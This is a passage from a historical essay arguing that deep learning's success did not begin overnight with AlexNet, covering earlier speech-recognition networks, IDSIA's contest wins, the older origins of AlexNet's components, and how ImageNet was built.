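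Google's system reached many more people. On 6 August 2012, Vanhoucke (2012) told users of the latest version of Android in *Speech Recognition and Deep Learning* that when they spoke to their phones, "chances are, you are talking to a neural network". He said errors had fallen by over 20%, which agrees with the 23% in the paper. Three years later, Sak, Senior and colleagues (2015) wrote in *Google voice search* that the change had replaced a method that had been the industry standard for 30 years.

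The switch was not complete, even at Google. Its separate Google Voice transcription service had used Gaussian mixtures since its launch in 2009, and Google announced a neural replacement only in 2015, according to *The neural networks behind Google Voice transcription* (Beaufays, 2015). The Bing experiment used stored queries, so it does not show whether the live service used deep networks in 2010.

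Vanhoucke credited the progress to larger databases of speech, more computing power, including GPUs, and a better understanding of how to scale the algorithms. Hsu says AlexNet brought together nearly the same three elements for the first time. That may be true of image recognition, but Google's team already had about two billion frames of voice data and had trained its network on GPUs, and people were using the resulting speech recognition on their phones.

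### Why speech rarely opens the story

Three of the four groups worked for companies. Outsiders couldn't rerun an experiment on Google's recordings, but the companies published their papers and advertised them, so secrecy doesn't explain why the work was neglected. Chang (2011), in *Speech Recognition Leaps Forward*, a feature on Microsoft's website, called the Switchboard work a "research breakthrough" more than a year before AlexNet's win.

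The test sets probably made the speech results harder to popularize. Most readers have never heard of TIMIT or Switchboard, and a magazine can print a photograph from ImageNet more easily than a telephone call. But most readers hadn't heard of ImageNet in 2012 either, and writers could use the reader's own phone as a familiar example of speech recognition, as MIT Technology Review did in 2013.

A hybrid system is also hard to summarise. "A neural network learned to recognise photographs" is a fair one-line summary of AlexNet. A similar summary for speech would have to explain that the network scored frames of audio for a hidden Markov model, which combined the scores with a language model, and that an older recogniser had labelled the training data. This complexity may have mattered more to specialists than to journalists, who readily wrote that phones now used neural networks. Speech researchers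 could recognise the design as an improved version of one from the late 1980s.

The lack of a contest seems the strongest of these reasons. At ImageNet, rival teams tuned their own entries and the organisers scored them all in the same way. In speech, the laboratory that built the network usually also built the baseline, so readers had to judge whether the baseline was strong. Dahl and colleagues addressed this by pointing out that their simplest Gaussian system, with 24 hours of speech, came within 2.5 points of an earlier one that had used 130 hours of transcribed speech and about 2,000 more hours that users had confirmed by clicking on results. Even so, a historian who wants a single number from Switchboard has to choose between two correct results, a 32% improvement and a tie.

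### Was it a narrower demonstration than ImageNet?

A speech network with an 11-frame window processed about an eighth of a second of sound at a time and predicted the phonetic state of the middle frame. An older method, the hidden Markov model, then turned those predictions into words. AlexNet, by contrast, took in a whole photograph and classified it directly. The speech networks also started from features that engineers had designed, whereas AlexNet started from nearly raw pixels, so ImageNet was arguably the cleaner test of whether a network could learn its own features.

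Speech researchers also had some evidence that networks did better when engineers processed the sound less. Hinton and colleagues report that on TIMIT, the best networks using the standard 39 numbers had an error rate of 22.4%. The best using a less processed description of the sound, which suits Gaussian mixtures badly, had an error rate of 20.7%. Google's team also gave its voice-input network the less processed version and let it learn the useful features. However, none of these systems worked from the raw recording.

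The method was also hard to carry over to images. The speech networks in the table were fully connected, whereas AlexNet was convolutional and did not use layer-by-layer pre-training. A vision researcher who read the Switchboard paper in 2011 would have learned that deep networks could beat a well-tuned statistical method on a hard problem, but would not have found a design to copy for images.

The evidence from speech was also broader than the 2012 ImageNet result, which was one team's win on one dataset. Three companies had replaced the same component on five tasks, with between 24 and nearly 6,000 hours of training data, and errors fell each time. By December 2013, Seide (2013) had reported a relative error reduction of over 40% on Switchboard in *Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks for Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition*, and called it "arguably the largest gain" from any single technology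 in speech recognition. He was describing his own work, but a 32% reduction had already been published when AlexNet won.

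## What did the Swiss laboratory IDSIA win in 2011?

IDSIA, an AI institute near Lugano in Switzerland, already had a network design for images that vision researchers could copy, which the speech papers had not given them. Dan Cireşan, Ueli Meier, Jonathan Masci, Luca Gambardella and Jürgen Schmidhuber were training deep convolutional networks there on GPUs. In 2011 their networks won two international contests, one on German traffic signs and one on Chinese handwriting. In the spring of 2012 they won a third, on microscope images of nerve tissue. These wins disprove the second claim in the overnight-success story, that no deep network trained on GPUs had won a contest before AlexNet. How much credit they deserve is harder to settle, and depends on what the contests tested.

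### How the networks worked

The laboratory started with handwritten digits. In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (2010), Cireşan, Meier, Gambardella and Schmidhuber trained fully connected networks on MNIST, a standard collection of digit images. Their best network misread 35 of the 10,000 test digits, four fewer than the previous best result of 39 (0.39%).

The method was more remarkable than the score. While the speech teams at Toronto and Microsoft were pre-training their networks layer by layer, the IDSIA team used only backpropagation, which it called an "ancient algorithm". It trained on a GPU, as a few others had done before, and measured more than 40 times the speed of an ordinary processor. The team concluded that progress in hardware "may be more important than advances in algorithms and software".

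The later systems added convolution, max pooling and averaging over several networks. Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber (2012), in *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification*, describe the whole design, and their traffic-sign network is a good example. Its input is a colour image of 48 by 48 pixels. The first layer moves 100 filters of 7 by 7 pixels across the image, one pixel at a time. A 7-pixel filter fits into a 48-pixel row in 48 − 7 + 1 = 42 positions, so each filter produces a grid of 42 by 42 outputs. Max pooling then divides the grid into squares of 2 by 2 and keeps only the largest number in each:

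y = max(x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄)

This shrinks the grid to 21 by 21. The remaining numbers still show whether a pattern is present and roughly where, but moving the pattern by a pixel often doesn't change them. Two more rounds of convolution and pooling leave 250 grids of 3 by 3 numbers. A fully connected layer of 300 neurons combines them, and the last layer gives a probability for each of 43 kinds of sign. These dimensions give about 1.5 million weights, a fortieth of AlexNet's 60 million.

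During training, the program adjusted the weights after every image. Before each pass through the data, it also shifted, scaled and rotated the images at random, and bent handwritten characters as if they were on a rubber sheet. The network therefore rarely trained on exactly the same image twice, which reduced overfitting. On CIFAR-10, the collection of small photographs on which Krizhevsky had tested his code, shifting the images by up to 5% cut the error from 28% to 20%.

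Finally, the team trained several networks and averaged their answers. If network i gives category c the probability pᵢ(c | x) for image x, the combined system uses

p(c | x) = (1/n) · Σᵢ pᵢ(c | x)

The networks started from different random weights, and some were given versions of the images with the contrast or width adjusted. They therefore made different mistakes, and averaging their outputs cancelled many of them. On MNIST, 35 networks had an average error rate of 0.44% individually and 0.23% together. A single network trained on all seven versions of the digits had an error rate of 0.52%, so the improvement came from the averaging rather than the extra versions. By February 2012, the combined error rate was close to the human rate, which is about 0.2% according to a 1995 paper that the team cites.

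### German traffic signs

The traffic-sign contest is the best documented of the wins, because the organisers published every entry and tested people on the same images. They had recorded about ten hours of video while driving around Germany and cut out 51,840 images of signs in 43 categories. *Man vs. Computer* (Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues, 2012) reports that the images came from more than 1,700 physical signs. The organisers put all the images of each sign into either the training set or the test set, so no system could succeed by remembering a particular sign.

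The first of the contest's two stages, in January 2011, was extremely close. According to the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark's *Results for IJCNN 2011 competition (1st stage)*, IDSIA's best entry got 98.98% of the images right, and Pierre Sermanet and Yann LeCun's convolutional network got 98.97%, a difference of one or two images. IDSIA's entry combined a convolutional network with a second network that worked from hand-designed features supplied by the organisers. IDSIA's best entry without those features scored 98.46%, below the 98.81% average for people, so Sermanet and LeCun had the best system at that stage that learned all its features from the images.

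The organisers held the final at a neural-network conference in San Jose, California, that summer, partly to prevent cheating. By then IDSIA had dropped the hand-designed features and was averaging the outputs of 25 convolutional networks. The results below come from Stallkamp and colleagues. The last column applies their percentages to the 12,630 test images.

| Entry in the final | Method | Correct | Errors |
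|---|---|---|---|
| IDSIA | 25 convolutional networks | 99.46% | 68 |
| Best individual person | | 99.22% | about 100 |
| Average person | | 98.84% | about 150 |
| Sermanet and LeCun | Convolutional network | 98.31% | about 210 |
| CAOR | Decision trees on hand-designed features | 96.14% | about 490 |
| Organisers' baseline | Linear classifier on hand-designed features | 95.68% | about 550 |

The usual comparison, 99.46% against 98.84%, is between IDSIA's system and the average person. To get that average, the organisers showed each of 32 people about 400 images. They then tested eight people on a smaller set, picked the best one and had that person classify the entire test set over several sessions. IDSIA's paper says that its system halved the human error rate, which is true compared with the average person, but the reduction was about a third compared with the best individual. That smaller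 difference was still unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.014), though the best individual beat every other machine in the final by a wide margin.

Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2012), in *Multi-column deep neural network for traffic sign classification*, describe their method as the only one with a "better-than-human" recognition rate. This is accurate, but the task was narrow. Each image contained one sign, which the organisers had already found and cropped. The system's advantage came mainly from speed limit signs. It got 99.47% of them right, compared with 98.32% for the best person, whose mistakes were often on digits too small to read. The system made some mistakes on signs with a unique shape, such as the stop sign, where the person made none. One diamond-shaped right-of-way sign, overexposed in half its images, caused more than 15% of the system's errors. Stallkamp and colleagues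 add that the test was unfamiliar to the people taking it and unlike real traffic.

The comparison with other machines matters more for the history of deep learning. The best system without a convolutional network had an error rate of 3.86%, and IDSIA's rate of 0.54% was 86% lower. AlexNet's equivalent reduction on ImageNet was 37%. The traffic-sign task was much easier, as a linear classifier that needed little computation could get over 95% right. Even so, convolutional networks from two different laboratories took the first two places, so a vision researcher could not easily have attributed the result to one team's luck or special skill.

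The organisers of the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark have kept it open to new entries. In its *Results*, IDSIA's 2011 entry is still second, behind a later convolutional network that scored 99.71%.

### Chinese handwriting

A system for recognizing Chinese characters has to tell thousands of categories apart, many of them very similar. The 2011 contest took place at the International Conference on Document Analysis and Recognition, and systems in its "offline" task received only a picture of each finished character, with no record of how the pen had moved. Zhang, Bengio and Liu (2016) confirm that IDSIA won this task with a convolutional network. They add that every system in the previous contest, in 2010, had used traditional methods.

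Their account is useful because it comes from outside the Swiss laboratory. One of the three, Yoshua Bengio, also co-wrote the *Nature* review that Schmidhuber attacked for misassigning credit, so he had no obvious reason to flatter IDSIA.

In February 2012, Cireşan and colleagues at IDSIA reported training a network on a public dataset of 938,679 handwritten characters in 3,755 categories. Its error rate on characters by 60 new writers was 6.5%, compared with 10.01% for the best earlier method. For the "online" version of the dataset, which includes the pen's movements, they drew the characters as pictures and gave these to the same kind of network. This discarded the order of the strokes, but still reduced the error rate from 7.61% to 5.61%. One pass through the training data took 3.4 hours on their GPU system, and they estimated that the whole training would have taken more than a year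 without it.

### Neurons under the microscope

The third contest was about tracing nerve cells. To map a nervous system, neuroscientists slice the tissue very thinly, photograph each slice with an electron microscope and mark the membranes between cells. Doing this by hand takes thousands of hours. The organisers supplied 30 marked images from a fruit-fly larva for training and 30 unmarked ones for the test, each 512 pixels square. Entries closed on 1 March 2012, and the workshop took place in Barcelona at a conference held from 2 to 5 May, according to ImageJ's *Segmentation of neuronal structures in EM stacks challenge*.

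IDSIA treated the task as classifying each pixel as membrane or not membrane. In *Deep Neural Networks Segment Neuronal Membranes in Electron Microscopy Images*, Cireşan, Giusti and colleagues describe a network that took a square window of 65 or 95 pixels a side and estimated the probability that the center pixel was membrane. The program repeated this for each of the nearly 8 million pixels in the test images and averaged the estimates of four networks. The training set had only 30 images, but they yielded 3 million windows.

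Counting wrong pixels would be a poor way to score such a system. A gap of one pixel in a membrane is a tiny error by that measure, yet it joins two neurons into one. The organisers therefore compared whole regions. Let pᵢⱼ be the probability that a random pixel lies in region i of the system's map and region j of the experts' map, and let sᵢ and tⱼ be the probabilities for each map separately. The score was

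V = Σᵢⱼ pᵢⱼ² / (½ Σᵢ sᵢ² + ½ Σⱼ tⱼ²)

The top line is the chance that two random pixels lie in the same region on both maps. The score is 1 if the maps match exactly and falls if the system splits a cell or merges two.

*Crowdsourcing the creation of image segmentation algorithms for connectomics* (Arganda-Carreras, Turaga and colleagues, 2015) gives IDSIA's score as 0.944, ahead of 0.929 for the next of the 13 teams. Two human experts scored 0.971 and 0.997 against their own agreed version. IDSIA's paper says that it beat its rivals "by a large margin", but the organisers' figures are less impressive, since the uncertainties on the two leading scores were 0.011 and 0.008. On an alternative measure the organisers tried afterwards, IDSIA led a different runner-up by only 0.001. It also beat one of the human experts on that measure, by 0.968 to 0.941, but that lead disappeared when the organisers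 thinned the cell borders on every map to the same width. IDSIA's own paper reports three error measures, and the system beat a human only on pixel error, which the paper calls unsuitable for this task.

The winners had no previous experience with electron-microscope images, but their general-purpose convolutional network, trained on GPUs, beat programs that specialists had designed for the job. Arganda-Carreras and colleagues write that neuroscientists had been sceptical of convolutional networks since the first reports in 2007, and that the Barcelona workshop may have been the turning point. That workshop took place five months before the ImageNet workshop in Florence. By 2014 convolutional networks were a dominant approach in that field.

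### The dispute over credit

Schmidhuber has argued for years that the standard history gives his laboratory too little credit. In *My First Deep Learning System of 1991 + Deep Learning Timeline 1962-2013* (2013), he writes that its networks were the first deep learners to win official international contests, in 2009, and had won eight by 2012. He also claims the first "superhuman" visual recognition results, in 2011. Not all eight wins came from the GPU-trained image networks, since the count begins a year before the 2010 digit paper. His later critique of the *Nature* review is part of the same argument.

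Krizhevsky and colleagues, who made AlexNet, knew about IDSIA's work and cite two of its papers. They mention its digit result as an example of a simple task on which machines were close to human performance, and list IDSIA's work among earlier uses of distorted training images. They also compare their own network, split across two GPUs, with IDSIA's parallel "columns", noting that the two halves of AlexNet exchange information while IDSIA's columns are independent. They do not mention that IDSIA had already beaten the alternatives in open competition.

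The usual reply to Schmidhuber is that IDSIA's tasks were too easy to settle the matter. They had few categories and small, neatly centred images, and the results did not persuade vision researchers. Hsu makes a version of this argument. The table compares IDSIA's main image tasks with ImageNet.

| Task | Categories | Training examples | Input to the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 43 | about 39,000 | 48 × 48, colour |
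| Chinese characters | 3,755 | 938,679 | 48 × 48, grey |
| Neuron membranes | 2 | 3 million windows | 65 × 65 or 95 × 95, grey |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 10 | 50,000 | 32 × 32, colour |
| ImageNet contest (AlexNet) | 1,000 | 1.2 million | 224 × 224, colour |

The point about categories is right for traffic signs but wrong for Chinese characters, which had nearly four times as many categories as ImageNet and almost as many training images. The point about image size holds for every row. Centring is a fair objection to the signs and characters, but not to CIFAR-10, whose photographs show animals and vehicles off-centre, partly cut off and against varied backgrounds. Cireşan and colleagues reduced the best error rate on CIFAR-10 from 18.50% to 11.21%. By February 2012, IDSIA had therefore shown that its networks could handle thousands of categories in one task and natural photographs in another,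 but ImageNet required both at once, at a much higher resolution.

The wins could be good evidence without persuading anyone. Vision researchers had a fair chance to see the evidence, because IDSIA presented its February paper at their main conference in June 2012. Yet Arganda-Carreras and colleagues write that mainstream vision researchers had resisted convolutional networks for decades, and that opinions changed "with surprising speed" after the AlexNet paper. Schmidhuber and Cireşan are among the 24 co-authors on the Arganda-Carreras article. Three of the contest's organisers wrote the text, so it may not be Schmidhuber's own view, but he put his name to an account in which ImageNet changed researchers' minds.

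Few people dispute that IDSIA won contests with GPU-trained convolutional networks before AlexNet existed, that AlexNet succeeded on a harder task, and that vision researchers switched only after that. People disagree about whether the credit should go to those who first showed that a method works or to those who got everyone else to adopt it. Schmidhuber has the better case on when deep networks began to win at image recognition, and 2011 is a more accurate date than 2012.

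AlexNet seems to have done more than repeat IDSIA's work with more data. Krizhevsky's program made about 90 passes through 1.2 million large photographs in five to six days, so each pass took roughly an hour and a half on two GPUs. IDSIA's system needed 3.4 hours to go through fewer than a million small grey characters. The networks differ too much for an exact comparison, and IDSIA's system probably left its hardware partly idle because it adjusted the weights after every image. But the gap suggests that IDSIA could not have got AlexNet's result just by running its 2011 program on ImageNet.

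## How much of the 2012 system was already decades old?

IDSIA's wins are evidence against the third claim in the overnight-success story, that AlexNet's method was new. The age of AlexNet's components is stronger evidence. Of the seven listed below, four were at least 20 years old in 2012, and only dropout dated from that year.

| Component | What it does in AlexNet | Earlier history |
|---|---|---|
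| Backpropagation | Works out how much each weight contributed to the error | Control theory, early 1960s; several versions for neural networks, 1974 to 1986 |
| Convolution with shared weights | Applies the same small filters across the whole image | Fukushima, 1979; LeCun's group, with backpropagation, 1989 |
| Rectified linear units | Turn negative totals into zero and leave positive ones alone | Fukushima, 1969; Hinton's laboratory, 2010 |
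| Max pooling | Keeps the largest output in each small neighbourhood | Speech networks, 1990; image networks, 1992 |
| Distorted training images | Give the network more varied examples | LeCun's group, 1990s |
| GPU training | Runs many calculations in parallel | First experiments, 2005; a convolutional network, 2006 |
| Dropout | Switches off neurons at random during training | Hinton's laboratory, July 2012 |

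### Where the parts came from

Kunihiko Fukushima, a Japanese researcher who modelled the visual system, built the first convolutional network, the Neocognitron. Schmidhuber dates it to 1979 and considers its structure very similar to that of the later contest winners. They differed mainly in training. Fukushima used local rules that adjusted each layer to the patterns it received, with no signal about whether the final answer was right. LeCun's group supplied that signal in 1989 by training the filters with backpropagation.

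Backpropagation has several inventors. LeCun, Bottou and colleagues (1998), in *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition*, trace the idea to control theory in the early 1960s, and write that its use for machine learning was not generally realised then. Schmidhuber's survey, *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014), dates its development to 1960 to 1981 "and beyond". In 1986 David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that it let networks learn several layers of useful features, and their work made it popular. Hsu writes that they "rediscovered" the algorithm. Shorter histories often don't distinguish this rediscovery from the original invention. A timeline in *The History Began from AlexNet* (2018), a survey of deep learning, lists "the backpropagation algorithm" by Hinton and others in 1985.

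A short conference paper has little room for historical references, and the list in the original AlexNet paper starts this history at least a decade too late. The oldest work on neural networks cited in the 2012 version is a 1990 paper by LeCun's group. Fukushima's 1980 article appears only in the 2017 reprint, for which Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote a new prologue and added references to early work on backpropagation by Seppo Linnainmaa, Paul Werbos, LeCun and Rumelhart's group.

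The rectified linear unit is the function f(x) = max(0, x). Older networks mostly used S-shaped functions, which flatten out for large positive and negative totals. This was a problem because backpropagation multiplies the error signal by the slope of the function at every layer. For the common S-shaped function 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), the slope is never more than 1/4. Over eight layers the slopes alone shrink the signal by a factor of at least

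4⁸ = 65,536

although large weights can offset some of the loss. The slope of max(0, x) is exactly 1 for any positive total, so the signal passes through active neurons undiminished.

Krizhevsky and colleagues ranked the rectified linear unit as their most important design feature. They tested it on CIFAR-10, where a four-layer network reached a training error of 25% six times faster than the same network with an S-shaped function. If that ratio held for AlexNet, each training run with the S-shaped function would have taken about a month instead of five to six days. The team credited the unit to a 2010 paper by Vinod Nair and Hinton, but Fukushima had used the same function in a model of vision in 1969.

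Distorting the training images was also standard practice. LeCun and colleagues added 540,000 shifted, stretched and slanted digits to their 60,000 originals, which reduced their network's error rate from 0.95% to 0.8%. By the Toronto team's count, AlexNet's random crops and mirror images produced 2,048 versions of each picture. The team also varied the colour and brightness, which reduced the top-1 error by more than a percentage point.

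Researchers had been using GPUs for neural networks for at least seven years by 2012, as Sevilla, Heim and colleagues point out in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022). Dave Steinkraus, Ian Buck and Patrice Simard argued for using GPUs in machine learning in 2005. Simard and two other colleagues trained a convolutional network on one in 2006, about four times as fast as on an ordinary processor. Nvidia had not yet released CUDA, so they had to express their calculations as graphics operations. By 2009 Rajat Raina and his colleagues had used a GPU to train a network with 100 million weights, more than AlexNet would have. Krizhevsky and colleagues cite none of these three papers, though they cite IDSIA's GPU work and an earlier article by Simard and Steinkraus on distorting images.

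### A network a thousand times larger

AlexNet's closest ancestor is LeNet-5, which LeCun's group built to read handwritten digits and described in 1998. LeNet-5 already had the same general plan, with convolution and pooling followed by fully connected layers.

| | LeNet-5 (1998) | AlexNet (2012) |
|---|---|---|
| Layers, as published | 7 | 8 |
| Weights | 60,000 | 60 million |
| Input | 32 × 32, grey | 224 × 224, colour |
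| Categories | 10 | 1,000 |
| Training images | 60,000 | 1.2 million |
| Passes through the data | 20 | about 90 |
| Hardware | One 200 MHz processor | Two GPUs |
| Training time | 2 to 3 days | 5 to 6 days |

The two layer counts differ more than they appear to, because LeCun's group counted two pooling layers and the Toronto team left its own out. Counted the Toronto team's way, LeNet-5 has five layers. In other respects, AlexNet closely resembles a scaled-up LeNet-5. About 97% of LeNet-5's weights and about 96% of AlexNet's are in the layers after the last pooling step, so the filters that detect most of the image features hold only a few per cent of the weights.

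The layer sizes in the two papers also give a rough idea of how far AlexNet was beyond the computers of the 1990s. LeNet-5 needs about 350,000 multiplications to process an image. AlexNet needs about 720 million, or some 2,000 times as many. During training, LeNet-5 processed 20 × 60,000 = 1.2 million images, counting repeats, and AlexNet about 90 × 1.2 million = 108 million, which is 90 times as many. The total work was therefore larger by a factor of about

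2,000 × 90 = 180,000

At the speed of the machine that trained LeNet-5 in two to three days, AlexNet would have taken between 1,000 and 1,500 years.

Faster ordinary processors alone would not have been enough by 2012. Sevilla and colleagues found that the computation used to train notable systems doubled about every 20 months before 2010, roughly in line with Moore's law, the steady improvement in computer chips. Fourteen years at that rate gives a 340-fold increase, but training would still have taken three to four years. The rest of the speedup had to come from GPUs and software that used them well.

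Memory was another obstacle. LeCun and colleagues considered it a serious drawback that one rival method had to keep 24 megabytes of digit images available. AlexNet's weights alone take up about 240 megabytes at the usual four bytes each. There was also no suitable training set for it. LeNet-5's digits were one of the larger collections at the time, and AlexNet overfitted badly even with 20 times as many images.

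LeCun's group had met the same limits on a smaller scale. For their 1998 paper, they tested a version of their 1989 network, LeNet-1, that had about 2,600 weights and misread 1.7% of the digits. They wrote that nobody had considered building a network like LeNet-5 in 1989 because it would have needed several weeks of training and more data than existed. They enlarged the network as machines and datasets grew, and each larger version made fewer mistakes.

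"Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition" (1998) attributed the then-recent success of learning systems to three developments: cheap, fast computers, large databases and better learning methods. Hsu gives almost the same three reasons for AlexNet's success in 2012. The explanation was at least 14 years old by then, though in 1998 it was about systems that read digits and cheques.

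### Useful, but out of fashion

LeNet-5 was a commercial success as the core of a system that the cash-machine maker NCR sold to banks for reading the amounts on cheques. LeCun and colleagues give the volume as several million cheques a day in their abstract but millions a month in their introduction. They add that many commercial programs for reading text used neural networks trained by backpropagation. This commercial use is another exception to the claim that neural networks had no notable success before 2012.

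Even so, many machine-learning researchers moved to support vector machines, the kind of classifier that later won the first two ImageNet contests. A support vector machine looks for the boundary that leaves the widest gap between two categories. Its training has a single best solution, whereas a neural network's result depends on its random starting weights. The comparison in the 1998 paper shows the method's appeal, as the best support vector machine had just matched LeNet-5's 0.8% error rate with distorted images.

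LeCun and colleagues found this remarkable because the support vector machine had no built-in knowledge of images. It would have done just as well if someone had scrambled the pixels of every image in the same way. The network's main remaining advantage was speed. A standard support vector machine needed about 14 million multiplications per digit, and an improved type about twice that, compared with roughly 400,000 for LeNet-5. This mattered a great deal to a bank, but it gave a researcher with a small dataset and no deadline little reason to take the trouble to train a network. LeCun's group expected the networks' advantage to become "more striking" as databases grew, but most image datasets stayed small for another decade.

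Other researchers were working on depth with recurrent networks, which feed their own output back in at the next step. A recurrent network that reads 100 steps of speech or handwriting in effect passes its error signal back through 100 layers, so the shrinking signal is a severe problem. Schmidhuber's survey dates its diagnosis to 1991. That year his own group had a partial remedy, which trained a stack of recurrent networks without labels. By 1995 the group had long short-term memory, or LSTM, which carries a value from step to step almost unchanged and learns from labelled examples. AlexNet is not recurrent and used none of this, but the work shows that researchers understood the main difficulty with deep networks two decades before 2012.

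In the 2000s, much of the support for neural-network research came from the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR). In 2004 it began a programme that Hinton directed, with LeCun and Bengio among its members. The CIFAR-10 collection of small photographs is named after the institute. Krizhevsky wrote his 2009 master's thesis on learning features from such images, and later used the collection to test parts of AlexNet. These included the rectified units and a step that scales down a filter's output when neighbouring filters respond strongly to the same spot. That step cut the error of a four-layer network from 13% to 11%, about the same as IDSIA's 11.21% in early 2012. The two laboratories therefore had similar error rates on small photographs before either had its result on large ones.

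### The rise and abandonment of pre-training

Between 2006 and 2011, many leading researchers thought the most important idea was that a deep network needed a special start before backpropagation could train it. A history that goes from LeNet-5 through faster chips to AlexNet would leave this idea out.

Krizhevsky and colleagues recall in their 2017 prologue that networks with many layers were very difficult to train in the 1980s, though these should have given the best results. Many researchers concluded from this experience that starting from random weights was hopeless. Backpropagation did train all of LeNet-5's filters from a random start, but a sceptic could treat it as a special case because convolution had greatly reduced the number of weights to learn.

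In 2006 Hinton's group offered a way round the problem with layer-by-layer training on unlabelled data. The building block was a restricted Boltzmann machine, which has a layer of visible units v, such as pixels, and a layer of hidden units h, with a weight w between each visible and each hidden unit. In its simplest form the procedure works like this:

1. Feed in an image and switch on each hidden unit j with probability σ(bⱼ + Σᵢ vᵢwᵢⱼ), where σ is the S-shaped function above and bⱼ is an adjustable constant.
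2. Run the machine backwards, from the hidden units to the visible ones, to produce a reconstruction of the image.
3. Calculate the hidden units again from the reconstruction, and change each weight by η(⟨vᵢhⱼ⟩image − ⟨vᵢhⱼ⟩reconstruction).
4. After many images, fix these weights and use the hidden units' outputs as the data for the next layer.
5. When all the layers are in place, add an output layer and train the whole network on labelled examples with backpropagation.

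The angle brackets in step 3 stand for averages, and η is again a small step size. If a pixel and a hidden unit are on together more often for real images than for reconstructions, the rule strengthens their connection. The hidden units gradually learn features from which the machine can rebuild its input. This training requires no labels. Backpropagation then starts with features that already describe the data and only has to adjust them.

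The idea had forerunners. Schmidhuber points to Dana Ballard's 1987 scheme for stacking networks that learn to reproduce their input, and to his own 1991 stack. But the 2006 work made deep networks respectable again for many researchers. In its timeline entry for 2006, *The History Began from AlexNet* credits Hinton's laboratory with solving "the training problem" for deep networks.

For several years most of the prominent work took this approach. Raina's 100-million-weight network was a deep belief network, which is a stack of these machines, and so were the first of the new speech networks. Krizhevsky used the method too, in an unpublished 2010 manuscript on convolutional deep belief networks for CIFAR-10, two years before AlexNet.

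By then there was evidence that pre-training might not be necessary. IDSIA set its 2010 digit record with backpropagation alone, and on Switchboard in 2011 pre-training lowered the word error rate by less than a point. Neither result settled the question for large photographs, because digits are an easy task and even a small gain was worth having in speech.

The AlexNet team left out unsupervised pre-training "to simplify our experiments", but wrote that they still expected it to help, especially if networks grew faster than the supply of labelled images. Their 15.3% entry did use pre-training, but it used labels throughout and had little in common with the 2006 method apart from the name.

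By 2017 Krizhevsky and colleagues were calling the old conclusion about random weights incorrect. On their account, the field had spent years trying to fix the wrong problem, when deep networks had needed "far more labeled data and hugely more computation".

That is probably too harsh on pre-training. Few people had a million labelled photographs before ImageNet, and with a few thousand labelled examples and plenty of unlabelled ones, it made sense to learn what one could from the unlabelled data. AlexNet left out pre-training, but it needed the rectified units that came out of that research. The Toronto team took them from Nair and Hinton's *Rectified Linear Units Improve Restricted Boltzmann Machines* and ranked them first among the network's features.

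Schmidhuber's group had made a similar change in the 1990s, moving from a stack of networks trained without labels to LSTM, which learned from labelled examples. In both cases, researchers first got deep networks working with unsupervised learning and then found a simpler way. In 2010, someone who knew the field well and extrapolated from its progress would have had good reason to expect the next big result to come from better pre-training.

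### What was new in 2012

The Toronto team also added techniques of its own, including dropout, which was only a few months old. All three of AlexNet's makers were among the five people who introduced it. Averaging the predictions of many models was a well-known way to reduce errors, but training many large networks took too long. Dropout approximates this averaging with less computation. It switches off different neurons at each training step, which in effect trains a huge number of overlapping networks that share their weights. At test time all the neurons are used, with their outputs halved to compensate. Dropout required about twice as many training steps.

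The team also devised its own way to split the network over two GPUs, which exchanged results only at certain layers to keep communication manageable. The two-GPU network's top-5 error was 1.2 points lower than that of a smaller network on one GPU. The scaling step that Krizhevsky had tried on CIFAR-10 lowered the error by another 1.2 points, and overlapping the pooling regions lowered it by 0.3.

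Together these three features come to 2.7 points, if their effects add up, which they may not. A single AlexNet had an error rate of 18.2%, eight points below the runner-up's 26.2%, so the three features account for about a third of the lead at most. The team did not publish comparable figures for dropout or the rectified units. It reported only that the network overfitted substantially without dropout, and that experiments on this scale would have been impossible with the older S-shaped functions. Much of the remaining lead must have come from training an old kind of network at a size and on a quantity of data that nobody had tried with photographs.

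Training the network took skill as well as hardware. Krizhevsky wrote fast GPU code for convolution, which the team released publicly, and adjusted the step size by hand during training, dividing it by ten whenever the error stopped falling. One simple gain came from averaging the network's predictions over ten crops of each test image, which cut the error on the 2010 test set from 18.3% to 17.0%, a slightly larger improvement than the two-GPU split had given.

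In 2017, Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote that much of the credit for their approach belonged to the pioneers who had spent many years developing convolutional networks. They called the labelled dataset from Li's group the "essential missing ingredient".

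## Who built the data and the contest?

Six researchers wrote the paper that announced ImageNet, about 49,000 paid workers checked its images, and a group of organisers used part of it to create a contest. This history of the training data makes it hard to defend the fourth claim in the overnight-success story, that a few people brought about deep learning.

### From a dictionary to a database

ImageNet's categories come from WordNet, a database of English words that the psychologist George Miller developed in the 1980s. WordNet groups words with the same meaning into synsets and links each synset to broader and narrower ones. A husky, for example, is a working dog, a dog, a carnivore and a mammal. In *On the genealogy of machine learning datasets*, a critical history of ImageNet, Denton, Hanna and colleagues (2021) trace the project to a meeting between Li, then a junior professor at Princeton,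 and the linguist Christiane Fellbaum, president of the WordNet consortium. Fellbaum mentioned an abandoned plan to find one picture for every concept in WordNet, and Li decided to collect hundreds for each.

Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009), in *ImageNet*, the paper that announced the database, describe the procedure:

1. Take a synset, such as "whippet", and send its synonyms to several image search engines.
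2. Widen the search with words from the parent categories ("whippet dog", "whippet greyhound") and with translations into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian.
3. Remove duplicates, which leaves more than 10,000 candidate images per synset on average.
4. Show the candidates to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for small payments, and ask whether each image contains the object.
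5. Keep the images that enough workers accept.

The team needed so many candidate images because it wanted 500 to 1,000 good ones per synset and only about 10% of search results were correct.

Deciding how many workers were "enough" took some care, because people disagree more about Burmese cats than about cats. For each synset, the team first had at least ten workers vote on every image in a random sample. From those votes it worked out a confidence score

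C(y, n) = P(the image is correct | y workers said yes and n said no)

For the remaining images, it collected votes only until the score reached a fixed threshold. The paper gives these scores for two synsets:

| Votes | Cat | Burmese cat |
|---|---|---|
| 1 yes | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| 1 yes, 1 no | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| 2 yes | 0.97 | 0.83 |
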